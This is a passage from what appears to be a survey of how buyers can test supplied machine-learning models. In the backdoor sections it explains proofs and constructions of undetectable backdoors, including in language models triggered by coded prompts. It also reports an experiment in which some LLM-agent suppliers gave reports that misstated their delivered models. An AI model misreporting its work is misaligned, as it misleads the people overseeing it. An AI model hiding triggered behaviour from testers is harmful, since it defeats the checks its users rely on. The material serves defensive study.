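This seems right, and it helps explain how a model trained on a limited number of photographs can read new ones. But the car maker needs to know which simple rule the model has learned, and a preference for simple rules does not settle that. Suppose that in the clear photographs used for the test, every stop sign is both red and octagonal, and no other sign is either. "Red" and "octagonal" are both simple rules, and they give the same answer on every test photograph but different answers when snow hides a stop sign's colour. The conditional policy in the lava grid is also simple, so a preference for simple rules does not rule it out.

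For the objection to succeed, its proponents would have to show that most models that pass the test also get the new inputs right, given this training method and this kind of shift. They would also have to show how large that majority is. Experimenters have measured both failures and successes on new inputs, so there is no general answer.

Testing on more clear-weather photographs will not help either. If a model is equally likely to pass that test whether or not its rule carries over to snow, further passes do not change the car maker's confidence that the rule carries over, unlike the failure-free miles in the self-driving example.

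The car maker would also have to know that the supplier used that training method. A supplier who deliberately hides a behaviour in the model is choosing the function the model computes, so evidence about what ordinary training tends to produce offers little reassurance.

### Models that detect a shift and decline to answer

The bounds so far assume that the model answers every input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) showed that much stronger guarantees are possible if the model may abstain. In its framework, PQ learning, the learner receives labelled examples from a distribution P and unlabelled examples from the distribution Q that the model will meet in use. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which the classifier will answer. With high probability, the share of P on which the classifier abstains plus the share of Q on which it answers wrongly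 must be at most a chosen ε. Q can be any distribution, but the correct answers must follow a fixed rule from a known class.

The definition sets no fixed limit on how often the model abstains in use, because it may have to decline every input if all of them are unlike the training data. The abstention rate on the inputs in use (Q) is at most the rate on the training distribution (P) plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If that distance is 20%, a model that declines 1% of ordinary photographs will decline at most 21% of inputs in use.

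The unlabelled examples are also necessary, and *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser's group with proving this. For example, a spammer who finds one forbidden image that a filter lets through can send it repeatedly. If the filter's rule for abstaining was fixed in advance, it will pass every copy, but a learner that sees the incoming images together can detect the suspicious cluster.

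Their algorithm, Rejectron, turns the agreement argument into a procedure:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with it on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, then search again among the remaining inputs.
4. Stop when no rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the new inputs. This takes at most 1/ε rounds.

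The algorithm works because the correct rule is one of the possible rivals. If the classifier were still wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs while agreeing on all the training data, so the search could not have stopped. The algorithm does not have to identify which rival is correct.

This guarantee requires a lot of data and computation. For a class of VC dimension 10, with a million labelled and a million unlabelled examples, the theorem guarantees at most about 7% wrong answers in use and 3.4% abstentions on the old distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, the combined rate of wrong answers and abstentions cannot shrink faster than the inverse square root of the amount of data, so cutting it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many examples. If even the best rule in the class has a small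 error rate η on both distributions, no method can guarantee a combined rate much below √η, which is on the order of 10% when η is 1%. The algorithm also has to find the best-fitting classifier in the class repeatedly, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes.

A variant called URejectron chooses where to abstain without using any labels. A requester can pair it with a classifier trained by someone else, though the guarantee then depends on that classifier belonging to the known class. In an experiment that trained on only lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mix of lower and upper case, URejectron achieved high accuracy and mostly rejected capitals. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstentions can affect some groups more than others. If a face classifier was trained mainly on light-skinned people, they would rather collect more varied data than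 have it decline to classify everyone else.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner accept or reject the new distribution as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have an error rate of at most ε on that distribution (soundness). If the training and new inputs have the same distribution, it must accept (completeness). Both requirements must hold with high probability. One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k input values. The learner rejects if any moment differs noticeably between the training and new inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so when enough moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also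 close on the new ones.

Completeness is a weak requirement, since it allows the learner to reject a harmless shift. If the correct rule lies outside the class, the error guarantee again depends on λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable. The efficient versions are also much too limited for recognising road signs. They cover simple rules such as halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and they need training inputs from a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. Even a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has about 400 trillion products of up to four pixel values.

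*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks, again with conditions on the training distribution but almost none on the new one. For networks with a single hidden layer of smooth units and bounded inputs, the running time is polynomial. For a single ReLU, a simple unit common in modern networks, the paper's general bound on the running time contains a factor that roughly squares each time the permitted error halves. Deeper networks can take much longer.

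Some conditions on the training data seem unavoidable. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that without them, rejecting whole distributions is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. Without such conditions, both are believed to be intractable even for halfspaces. The paper also showed that this difficulty can be avoided for halfspaces if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the new ones. This is encouraging for a requester that can pay people to label pictures it has designed, although nobody has shown that it works for large networks.

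A requester could still write abstention into its specification and use the challenge set to measure how often the model declines ordinary photographs. To check how often the model answers wrongly in snow, the requester would need labelled snow photographs. Without them, it would have to trust that the theorem's assumptions hold and that the supplier ran the algorithm properly. The car would also need a safe fallback for when the model declines. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which extends PQ learning to sequences of actions, concludes that any guarantee against arbitrary shifts requires either assumptions about the structure of the problem or a system that is allowed not to act.

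## Proofs that a model can hide behaviour from every practical test

A requester who suspects a particular weakness can usually test for it. A few photographs of snow-covered signs would expose a model that misreads them, and three grids without guardrails would almost certainly have exposed the conditional policy in Santos-Grueiro's simulation. But a requester who suspects a backdoor may not be able to find it, even knowing what to look for. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find, whichever inputs the tester chooses.

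Their example is a bank that has a firm called Snoogle train a model to approve or refuse loans. The model uses the customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount. The bank tests the model on records that Snoogle has not seen, and the model does well. But Snoogle has built it so that a tiny change to any refused application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, gets it approved. Finding the right change requires a secret key, so Snoogle can sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people whom the bank would otherwise turn down.

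Formally, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model and produces a secret key along with it. The other takes an input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input on which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell these models from the ones that honest training produces. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the security parameter, which roughly corresponds to the length of the key. For every efficient procedure A that examines a model and outputs yes or no, the difference

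|P(yes for an honest model) − P(yes for a backdoored model)|

must be negligible, which means that as n grows it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other such power.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no practical test that only queries the model can tell it from a clean one, and white-box undetectable if this holds even for tests that can use all the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because someone who has the weights can also run every black-box test.

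### Why a better challenge set does not help

The consequence for acceptance testing follows in four steps:

1. A challenge test is a procedure that examines a model and outputs yes (accept) or no (reject).
2. It is efficient, since it only runs the model on a list of inputs and counts the right answers.
3. If it accepted honest models noticeably more often than backdoored ones, it would be an efficient way of telling them apart.
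4. Undetectability means that no such way exists, so the two acceptance probabilities are almost equal.

This argument holds for any challenge set, as long as the bank has neither the key nor any input prepared with it. The bank can use a million records, include unusual customers, choose each record based on earlier answers, or alter records slightly to see whether the decision changes. If honest models have a 93% chance of passing the bank's test, backdoored ones have practically the same chance.

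These backdoors do not help a supplier pass off an inaccurate model. If honest training produces accurate models, the backdoored ones must be accurate too, or a challenge test would tell them apart. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, who showed how a supplier could disguise a model that is right on its training data and wrong everywhere else. An ordinary challenge test with a handful of fresh labelled examples would expose that model.

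Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that the risks of a planted backdoor "must be assumed" for any classifier from an untrusted party. That is fair as a statement about what tests can rule out. But the theorems do not show how often suppliers plant backdoors, and detectors may still catch cruder alterations of known kinds.

### Any model, if the tester sees only its outputs

The black-box proof uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign any message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The backdoored model gives exactly the same answer as the version without the backdoor, except on inputs that contain a valid signature of their own content, where the hidden behaviour appears. A tester without the secret key would therefore have to forge a signature to see any difference.

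Testers are also very unlikely to find the hidden behaviour by chance. In a simpler version of the proof, an input has to match a random secret pattern of n bits, and any given input does so with probability 2^−n. With 128 bits, a test on a billion inputs has about 3 chances in 10^30 of including a match. With signatures, even someone who can read the weights and searches deliberately cannot feasibly find an input on which the two models differ, although they may well notice the part that checks signatures and reject the model for that reason.

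This result holds for every training procedure, assuming only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on them. The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, so seeing doctored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. A bank that caught one doctored application would have reason to distrust the model, but it could not use that application to find others.

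### Small networks, even if the tester sees every weight

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that demanding the weights would not always help the bank. They proved this for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer (a layer of units between the input and the output). One kind is trained by the random Fourier features method, in which the trainer draws the hidden layer's weights from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and fits only the output weights to the data. A dishonest supplier can use the right data and follow the rest of this method exactly, but draw the hidden layer's weights from a slightly different distribution that depends on its secret. Adding the secret to an input then reverses the sign of every hidden unit's output, which reverses the decision.

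Nobody can detect this efficiently, because an efficient detector would also make it possible to tell the two distributions apart. Someone with a batch of random numbers from one of them could train a network with the numbers, then run the detector on it to learn which distribution they came from. Telling the distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible even for quantum computers, and are basing new encryption standards on them. The corresponding proof for networks of ReLU units relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

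A supplier could even give the bank a valid proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, because it tampered only with the random numbers. But anyone who sees an application before and after the change can work out the backdoor's key, which is the difference between the two, and use it to doctor other applications. The bank can also use the key to confirm that the backdoor exists.

The restriction to a single hidden layer is a more serious limitation, since most networks in use have many layers and training changes all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof also requires honest weights to come from a known random distribution, which those of a typical pre-trained network do not, and that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not test it on any real architecture. The 2026 paper presents a backdoor for pre-trained image classifiers, again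 with computational undetectability based on sparse PCA.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a further problem with the lattice-based backdoor. An outsider without the secret can efficiently find *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to mislead the model, that are stronger than those the secret provides. The backdoor remains undetectable, which implies that honest networks of this kind are equally easy to attack, because an attack that worked only on backdoored networks would be a way of detecting them. A bank using such a network would be at as much risk from strangers as from Snoogle.

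### Networks of any depth, if the supplier obfuscates them

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks, provided that honest suppliers obfuscate their models before delivery. Obfuscation makes a program's code unintelligible without changing its behaviour. A supplier may legitimately do this to protect its designs or the personal data that weights can reveal.

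The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does a strong technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, this technique guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. The backdoored and honest models don't meet this condition because their outputs differ on some inputs, so the proof considers a third program.

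The hidden behaviour occurs only when the input contains a secret password of λ bits. To check for it, the backdoored program expands the password into a number of 2λ bits and compares the result with a stored number. A third program is identical except that its stored number is truly random. No efficient procedure can detect this change, because the expansion uses a pseudorandom generator. But there are only 2^λ passwords and 2^(2λ) possible stored numbers, so the chance that any password expands to a random stored number is at most 2^−λ. If none does, the hidden behaviour can never occur, and the third program gives the honest model's output on every input. Obfuscation then makes the third program indistinguishable from the honest model to any efficient procedure, so no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored program from the honest model either.

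For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume that someone can hide a code in ordinary-looking text, for example by choosing which words to misspell. The delivered model contains both an honest and a malicious language model, and the malicious one responds when a prompt carries the code. They do not prove non-replicability for language models, so a person who saw one such prompt might be able to reuse the code.

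A requester can avoid this kind of backdoor by refusing obfuscated models. The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated network with an honest obfuscated network, and does not show that either looks like an ordinary trained one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already judged that indistinguishability obfuscation, applied naively, was too weak to give white-box undetectability for natural training procedures. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and Bogdanov and colleagues also describe this form of obfuscation as much too inefficient for practical use at present.

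### Deep networks, even against unlimited computing power

The guarantees so far assume that nobody has a fast way to forge signatures or solve lattice problems. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues removed this assumption for some deep networks by making the honest and backdoored models statistically close. They measure closeness by total variation distance, this time between distributions over complete models, including all their weights. If the distance is ε, the probability of any event, including acceptance by the requester, differs by at most ε between the two distributions, whatever test the requester uses and however much computing power it has.

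This ε is small but not negligible. If the first layer of the network turns n input values into m, ε is on the order of √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. For a million input values and a thousand outputs, √(m/n) is about 3%. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that achieves an advantage of this order by adding up the squares of all the first-layer weights. In this example, the total for an honest model averages a billion. The backdoor lowers it by about a thousand, while chance alone typically moves it by about 45,000. A requester using this test would need more than 20,000 separately built models to tell a dishonest supplier from an honest one with 95% reliability.

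This backdoor gives its owner a different power from Snoogle's. For any input, the owner can add the secret and obtain a distinct input that the model maps to almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that people could use such pairs to cause false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems. They measure the advantage over everyone else by the *backdoor strength*:

strength = (smallest output difference an efficient outsider can find) / (largest output difference the owner gets)

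The outsider has the whole model and may choose any pair of distinct inputs, whereas the owner has to produce a partner for every input. If the strength is above 1, the secret gives its owner something that nobody else can obtain in a feasible time. The theorem guarantees a strength on the order of

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β)

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. For the network with a million inputs, this is about 10^296 before dividing by β. Unlike the closeness of the models, this guarantee does need a cryptographic assumption, again that lattice problems are hard.

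The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a matrix of random Gaussian weights that reduces the number of values, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers are *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that they neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

The proof of strength requires the constraint on the later layers, which ensures that any two inputs with nearly equal outputs already have nearly equal values after the first layer, where finding such pairs is provably hard. But the constraint excludes ordinary classifiers, which erase differences by reducing many values to a few categories. The backdoor is undetectable even without the constraint, because the honest and backdoored training procedures differ only in the first layer, and later processing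 cannot increase the total variation distance between them. A road-sign classifier with a frozen random first layer could therefore contain an equally well-hidden backdoor, but there would be no proof that outsiders couldn't do just as well without the secret. Since most networks train their first layer, a requester might reasonably ask why a supplier had frozen it.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small network that meets the constraints, for 28 by 28 pixel pictures of clothing. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier identified the garment with about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. So the constraints allow some useful learning. But the first layer reduces 784 values only to 256. For those sizes, the formula gives a strength of about 0.02 even before dividing by β, so it guarantees no advantage.

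The backdoor may be far stronger in practice. In experiments on single layers with 100 inputs, using the planted secret brought the output to within 1.6 to 3.3 ten-billionths of zero, while the best of three other algorithms got only to within 0.03 to 0.13. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that with such a strong backdoor, the backdoored and clean models are no longer statistically close. They think it is plausible that no efficient test could tell the two apart, but they have not proved it.

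### Making a backdoor harmless without finding it

Even if a requester cannot detect a backdoor, it may be able to prevent or disable one. The backdoors in networks with random first layers depend on the supplier's choice of random numbers, so the requester can supply those numbers itself. If the first layer stays frozen, the requester can easily check it by comparing the delivered weights with the numbers it sent. If training changes the initial weights, the supplier has to prove that it started from the right ones. Verified training can in principle provide that proof. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also suggest having several servers generate the random numbers jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

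Proving that a model was trained as agreed takes the supplier considerably more work than the training itself. It also requires an agreed training algorithm, and a bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise may not be able to specify one. Even if the bank supplies the random numbers for a frozen first layer, the supplier could still plant something else in the layers it trains.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that training the delivered model a little further can completely fail to disrupt a backdoor. A supplier can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change at all. A requester would presumably find it suspicious if further training had no effect, but the backdoor would still be there.

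The bank can also run the model on many copies of an application, each with small random changes, and average the outputs. Suppose the outputs lie between −1 (refuse) and 1 (approve), the random changes are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and doctoring an application changes it by a distance r. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that doctoring can then move the averaged output by at most about 3.8 r/σ, no matter how the supplier built the model. If σ is 20 times r, the limit is 0.19.

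Averaging can make the model less accurate. The average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values and L is the fastest rate at which the right answer changes with the input. This bound requires the right answers to vary smoothly, but the bank can measure the actual loss of accuracy by running its challenge test on the averaged model.

The bank also has to know roughly how large the secret changes are. A supplier that knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop it may make the model useless. Kalavasis and colleagues accept that noise would disable their backdoor for classifiers, and that using a second language model to correct typos could disable their backdoor for language models. They expect modified backdoors to get past such defences. Averaging does not stop the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because adding the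 same noise to both inputs of a pair leaves their outputs almost equal.

Adding noise to an input also fails to correct a model that is wrong about all similar inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious returns. If the supplier has built the model to clear every return that resembles a favoured person's, averaging the model's answers over similar returns gives the same wrong answer.

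Their alternative is to remove backdoors without looking for them. The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, which might include the sum x + y that the user needs. The user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this 101 times with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right sum about 99% of the time, without the user having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

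The same idea works for a trained model if the right answers approximately follow a linear rule. To assess one tax return, the authority runs the model on random returns, each of which looks like an ordinary draw from the population, and combines the outputs into an answer for the original return. A model that passes the challenge test must be right about most ordinary returns, so few of the combined outputs can be corrupt.

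Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for polynomial rules and for a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The methods need only black-box access. They guarantee good average accuracy and essentially the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor, but individual answers can still be wrong. The methods rely on assumptions about the true rule, which the supplier cannot alter. The paper also shows that no method can work for every distribution. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) studied a different setting, in which the defender has the weights but no correctly labelled examples, and also found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

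If the true rule is as simple as these methods require, a requester could often learn it without a supplier, so the methods are useful only when they take fewer resources than training from scratch. To use them, the requester must also know how the answers for different inputs are related. An approximately linear rule is conceivable for tax returns, but nobody knows a comparable formula that would let the car maker identify a road sign from a model's answers about other signs chosen at random.

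## Experiments on models that pass the same test and then behave differently

Santos-Grueiro's theorem leaves open whether an honest supplier's ordinary training produces models that pass the test but fail on other inputs. To find out, other researchers have trained or ordered many models for one task, given them all the same test, and then tried the passing models on new inputs.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

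A neural network's weights usually start at random values, and the training algorithm goes through the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, and suppliers usually pick it arbitrarily. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the seed can change how a model behaves on new kinds of input while leaving its test score almost the same. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data.

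In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would have been about 11 points apart. The scores on ordinary photographs did not help in choosing between the copies, because their correlation with the scores on pixelated ones was too weak to distinguish from zero.

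The seed explains only a small part of the failure, though. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, far more than the copies' scores differed from one another. Testing one of these networks on pixelated photographs would have given a fair idea of how badly the other 49 would do.

D'Amour and colleagues found differences that matter more in an experiment on language models. They trained five copies of BERT, a language model from Google, and adapted each one 20 times to the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The 100 resulting models were right on 96.0% to 96.5% of held-out cases. The researchers then tested them on sentences that mention a profession and another person, and whose wording makes clear whom the pronoun refers to. They measured how much changing the pronoun's gender affected each model's tendency to link it to the profession, and compared this with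 the percentage of people in that profession who are women. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. A model's held-out accuracy was almost unrelated to how much it relied on them (a rank correlation of 0.08).

The same problem arises in a model of an epidemic that is simple enough to work through by hand. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people grows in proportion to

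e^((β − 1/D)t)

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. If this difference is 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or 1.2 with D at one day. Both fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and 1.5% in the second. A fitting algorithm will return one or the other depending on where it started. Doctors who know how long patients stay infectious could determine which is correct without more case counts.

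D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a model scores best on the training data by learning the wrong rule. Their example of such a case is a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks because doctors had marked the lesions they found suspicious. Any supplier who trained on those pictures and aimed for the best score would have delivered a model with the same fault. With underspecification, some of the possible models are fine, and a requester who can test for the right behaviour can choose one of them.

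### A staged acceptance with AI agents as suppliers

Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, ran the whole process of ordering a model, from the requester's description to the decision whether to accept the model. The suppliers were sixteen configurations of AI agents, each a language model with tools for writing files and running a simulator. An agent received a description of a device and measurements, and had to return a model that behaves like the device. The models were sets of equations assembled from a standard library of parts such as springs, coils and batteries. These equations can be read, unlike the weights of a neural network, so the experimenters could see how models that passed the same test differed.

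There were five devices: a damped weight on a spring, a sled with friction, an electric motor with a flywheel, a battery-powered drive train, and a real switching magnet. Frochte and Schmidt simulated the first four and added noise to the measurements, so they knew the right answer. They checked each delivery in several independent layers:

- **Conformance:** the model runs and represents the physics with permitted library parts, so an agent cannot simply fit a formula to the curves.
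- **Parameters:** fitted quantities such as mass and stiffness are close to their known values.
- **Behaviour:** the model reproduces the measurements to within a set error.
- **Energy balance:** in devices with a motor, the mechanical power leaving the electromechanical coupling equals the electrical power entering it, to within 1%.
- **Reading:** for seven of the magnet models, the person who built the magnet judged whether they could be adapted to a new design.

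They also compared each agent's report with the file it delivered. A run on a simulated device counted as solved if it passed the conformance and behaviour layers.

For the behaviour layer, Frochte and Schmidt divided the model's typical (root-mean-square) error on each measured output by the known noise level σ, and required the ratio to be at most √2. Even a perfect model has a ratio of about 1, since it cannot predict the noise. A systematic error b raises the expected squared error to σ² + b², so the rule accepts systematic errors up to the size of the noise. The agents could see all of these measurements, although they had to leave one experiment out of the fitting. Frochte and Schmidt therefore ran five more experiments that no agent had seen.

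Seven of the sixteen configurations never came close enough to the measurements. The other nine made 138 attempts at the simulated devices and solved 80. Two of the nine, using Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, succeeded every time. The five hidden experiments confirmed 72 of the 80 solved runs, so a pass was usually right within the range of the supplied experiments.

### What the behaviour test caught

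The behaviour test rejected 47 models that had passed the conformance check. Of these, 41 were already too inaccurate on the measurements the agents had used for fitting. The files for two of those 41 models still contained the starting values instead of the fitted ones. In one case, the report listed values within 0.1% of the truth, while the model in the file had an error 750 times the noise.

The other 39 were poor fits, with a median error ratio of 3.6. In 23 cases the agent reported the excess error or a limitation of the model but delivered the model anyway. A requester that ran even this simple test would have rejected all of them.

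The order was partly at fault because it gave the noise level but not the acceptance rule. Frochte and Schmidt repeated three combinations of agent and device in which such failures had been common. With the rule stated, 13 of 24 runs solved the task, compared with none of nine under the original text. They could not say how much the change would help elsewhere, because they had picked combinations that had done badly, but stating the rule takes a requester almost no effort.

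Several suppliers made some of the same errors. Eight runs, with language models from four vendors, got the sled's mass wrong by about 2.5%. All eight had joined the sampled values of the applied force with straight lines, which turned sudden steps into ramps. A requester that compared models from several suppliers would have found that they agreed closely on the wrong mass, much like the independently written programs that failed together.

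### A model that creates energy

One model of the drive train matched the measurements with an error ratio of at most 1.03 and passed all five hidden experiments. Over a 20-second experiment, it drew 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy.

A permanent-magnet motor turning at speed ω generates a voltage kω, and a current i produces a torque ki, where k is the same constant in both. The electrical power the motor takes in, kωi, therefore equals the mechanical power it puts out. The agent built its motor from separate parts and fitted the two constants independently. It got 0.614 for the voltage constant k_e and 1.158 for the torque constant k_t, so its motor put out 1.885 times the power it took in.

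More measurements of the same kind could not have revealed this. The current in the model follows

L di/dt = U − Ri − k_e ω

where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance and L the inductance. If U, R, L and k_e are all multiplied by the same number, the current stays the same. The torque k_t i then stays the same too, and so does the speed. Current and speed were the only outputs anyone measured, so infinitely many models fit equally well, and only the physical law that k_e equals k_t picks out the right one. Independent data on the battery would also have exposed the error, because the model's battery voltage was about 1.87 times too low.

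The conformance check rejected this model, but for an unrelated reason. The model tracked the battery's charge with its own equation, which the rules did not allow. Frochte and Schmidt found that if a library part replaced that equation, the model would pass both the conformance and behaviour checks and still create energy. Of the 68 models with a motor that they could simulate, only this one failed the energy check, which takes one simulation. Sixty-four of the 68 used the library's motor part, which has a single constant and cannot create energy, so the requirement to use standard parts had probably prevented many such errors.

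### Different structures and what happens when the device changes

The drive-train models that passed had at least eight different arrangements of parts. Most differences were harmless, such as whether the rotor and the load counted as one rotating mass or two. But some models had friction that grew with speed, as in the true device, while others had a constant friction torque of about 17.4 newton metres. In the experiments, the speed hardly varied once the drive was running, so the true friction stayed between 14 and 17 newton metres, while the brake applied 50 to 600.

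The acceptance rule contributed to this. A statistical comparison of the two kinds of friction clearly favoured the right one, with a difference of about 300 in the chi-squared measure of fit. But both had typical errors well below the limit, so the rule accepted both. A requester with several passing models could compare how well they fit instead of treating every pass as equal.

Frochte and Schmidt also tested whether the models would still work for a modified device. For three of the devices, they increased one property by half, such as the weight's mass or the motor's resistance, made the same change in each delivered model, and compared the model with the modified device. In a separate test, they left the devices unchanged and tripled the inputs. The table gives the range of each model's worst error ratio across the models that had passed the behaviour test.

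| Device | Passing models | Error ratio on modified devices | Still within the rule | Error ratio with triple inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped weight | 19 | 1.05–1.11 | 19 | 1.06–1.33 |
| Motor with flywheel | 20 | 1.06–1.17 | 20 | 1.03–6.28 |
| Sled with friction | 19 | 1.01–4.9 | 6 | 1.01–1,035 |

All 39 models of the weight and the motor remained accurate on the modified devices. For the sled, the supplied experiments used only three levels of force, too few to determine how its friction works, and 13 of the 19 models failed, 11 of them narrowly and on a single experiment. The differences were much larger with triple inputs. Of two sled models that had passed the same test, one was still accurate to within the noise and the other was off by about a thousand times the noise.

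Frochte and Schmidt also fitted general-purpose formulas with no physical parts to the same data. One passed the behaviour test for the damped weight and all five hidden experiments, but on the modified devices its error was more than 270 times the noise. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the formula had no mass setting to change. When the researchers translated its coefficients into mass, stiffness and damping, it handled the modified devices well. Most neural networks cannot be translated this way, so a car maker cannot adjust a road-sign model for snow.

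There was no known right answer for the magnet, so the behaviour test used nine features, such as closing times. Two models met all nine, and the builder considered their behaviour indistinguishable. After reading the files, the builder would have adapted one to a new design but refitted the other, because its fitted lengths and areas did not correspond to anything in the real magnet. This is one expert's opinion, and the simulated devices were close to textbook examples. The study is good evidence that such differences exist among passing models, but it provides little evidence of how common they are in commercial orders.

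### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar sources

Challenge sets often come from the same sources as the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this can inflate a score. Fomin trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts, such as instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI agent, using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. He scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen malicious prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one.

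The AUC was 0.997 on ordinary held-out examples, which came from only six of the datasets, and 0.996 in a conventional cross-validation over all of them. Fomin also left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others, and tested on the one left out. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose to 8.8%, from 0.3% on the ordinary held-out examples. Across classifiers built on four language models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on left-out datasets than in cross-validation.

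The classifiers had partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so knowing the source was enough to label these prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. The gap also appeared in a group of datasets with both kinds of prompt, where it was 12.5 points. Several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, did not close it.

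Here a different seed would not have helped, because the shortcut worked on the training data. A requester can test for such a shortcut by withholding all the data from one source. A car maker with photographs from ten countries could withhold all those from one country, whereas a random split like DanKu's would normally put every country in both the training and test data. But the result for one withheld source may not hold for another. In Fomin's comparison, the loss of accuracy ranged from about 1 point for one dataset to 25 for another.

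A requester with white-box access might look for shortcuts inside the model. A common method is to check whether a linear formula can calculate the right quantity, such as the energy of a pendulum, from the model's internal values. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, applied this check to twelve models on a task with a built-in shortcut. All twelve passed perfectly. On new inputs, where the shortcut no longer worked, six were right every time and the other six only 14% of the time.

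The check had shown that the information was present in all twelve models, but six did not use it. Liao and Cao tested for use by inserting the internal value from one input into the model's calculation for another and seeing whether the output changed to match. A score based on this test correlated at 0.97 with accuracy on new inputs. That figure overstates the score's precision, because the models fell into two distinct groups and any measure that separated the groups would have a high correlation. The requester also has to know which quantity a good model should use, which might be shape for road signs but is unknown for many tasks.

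### When the old score predicts the new one

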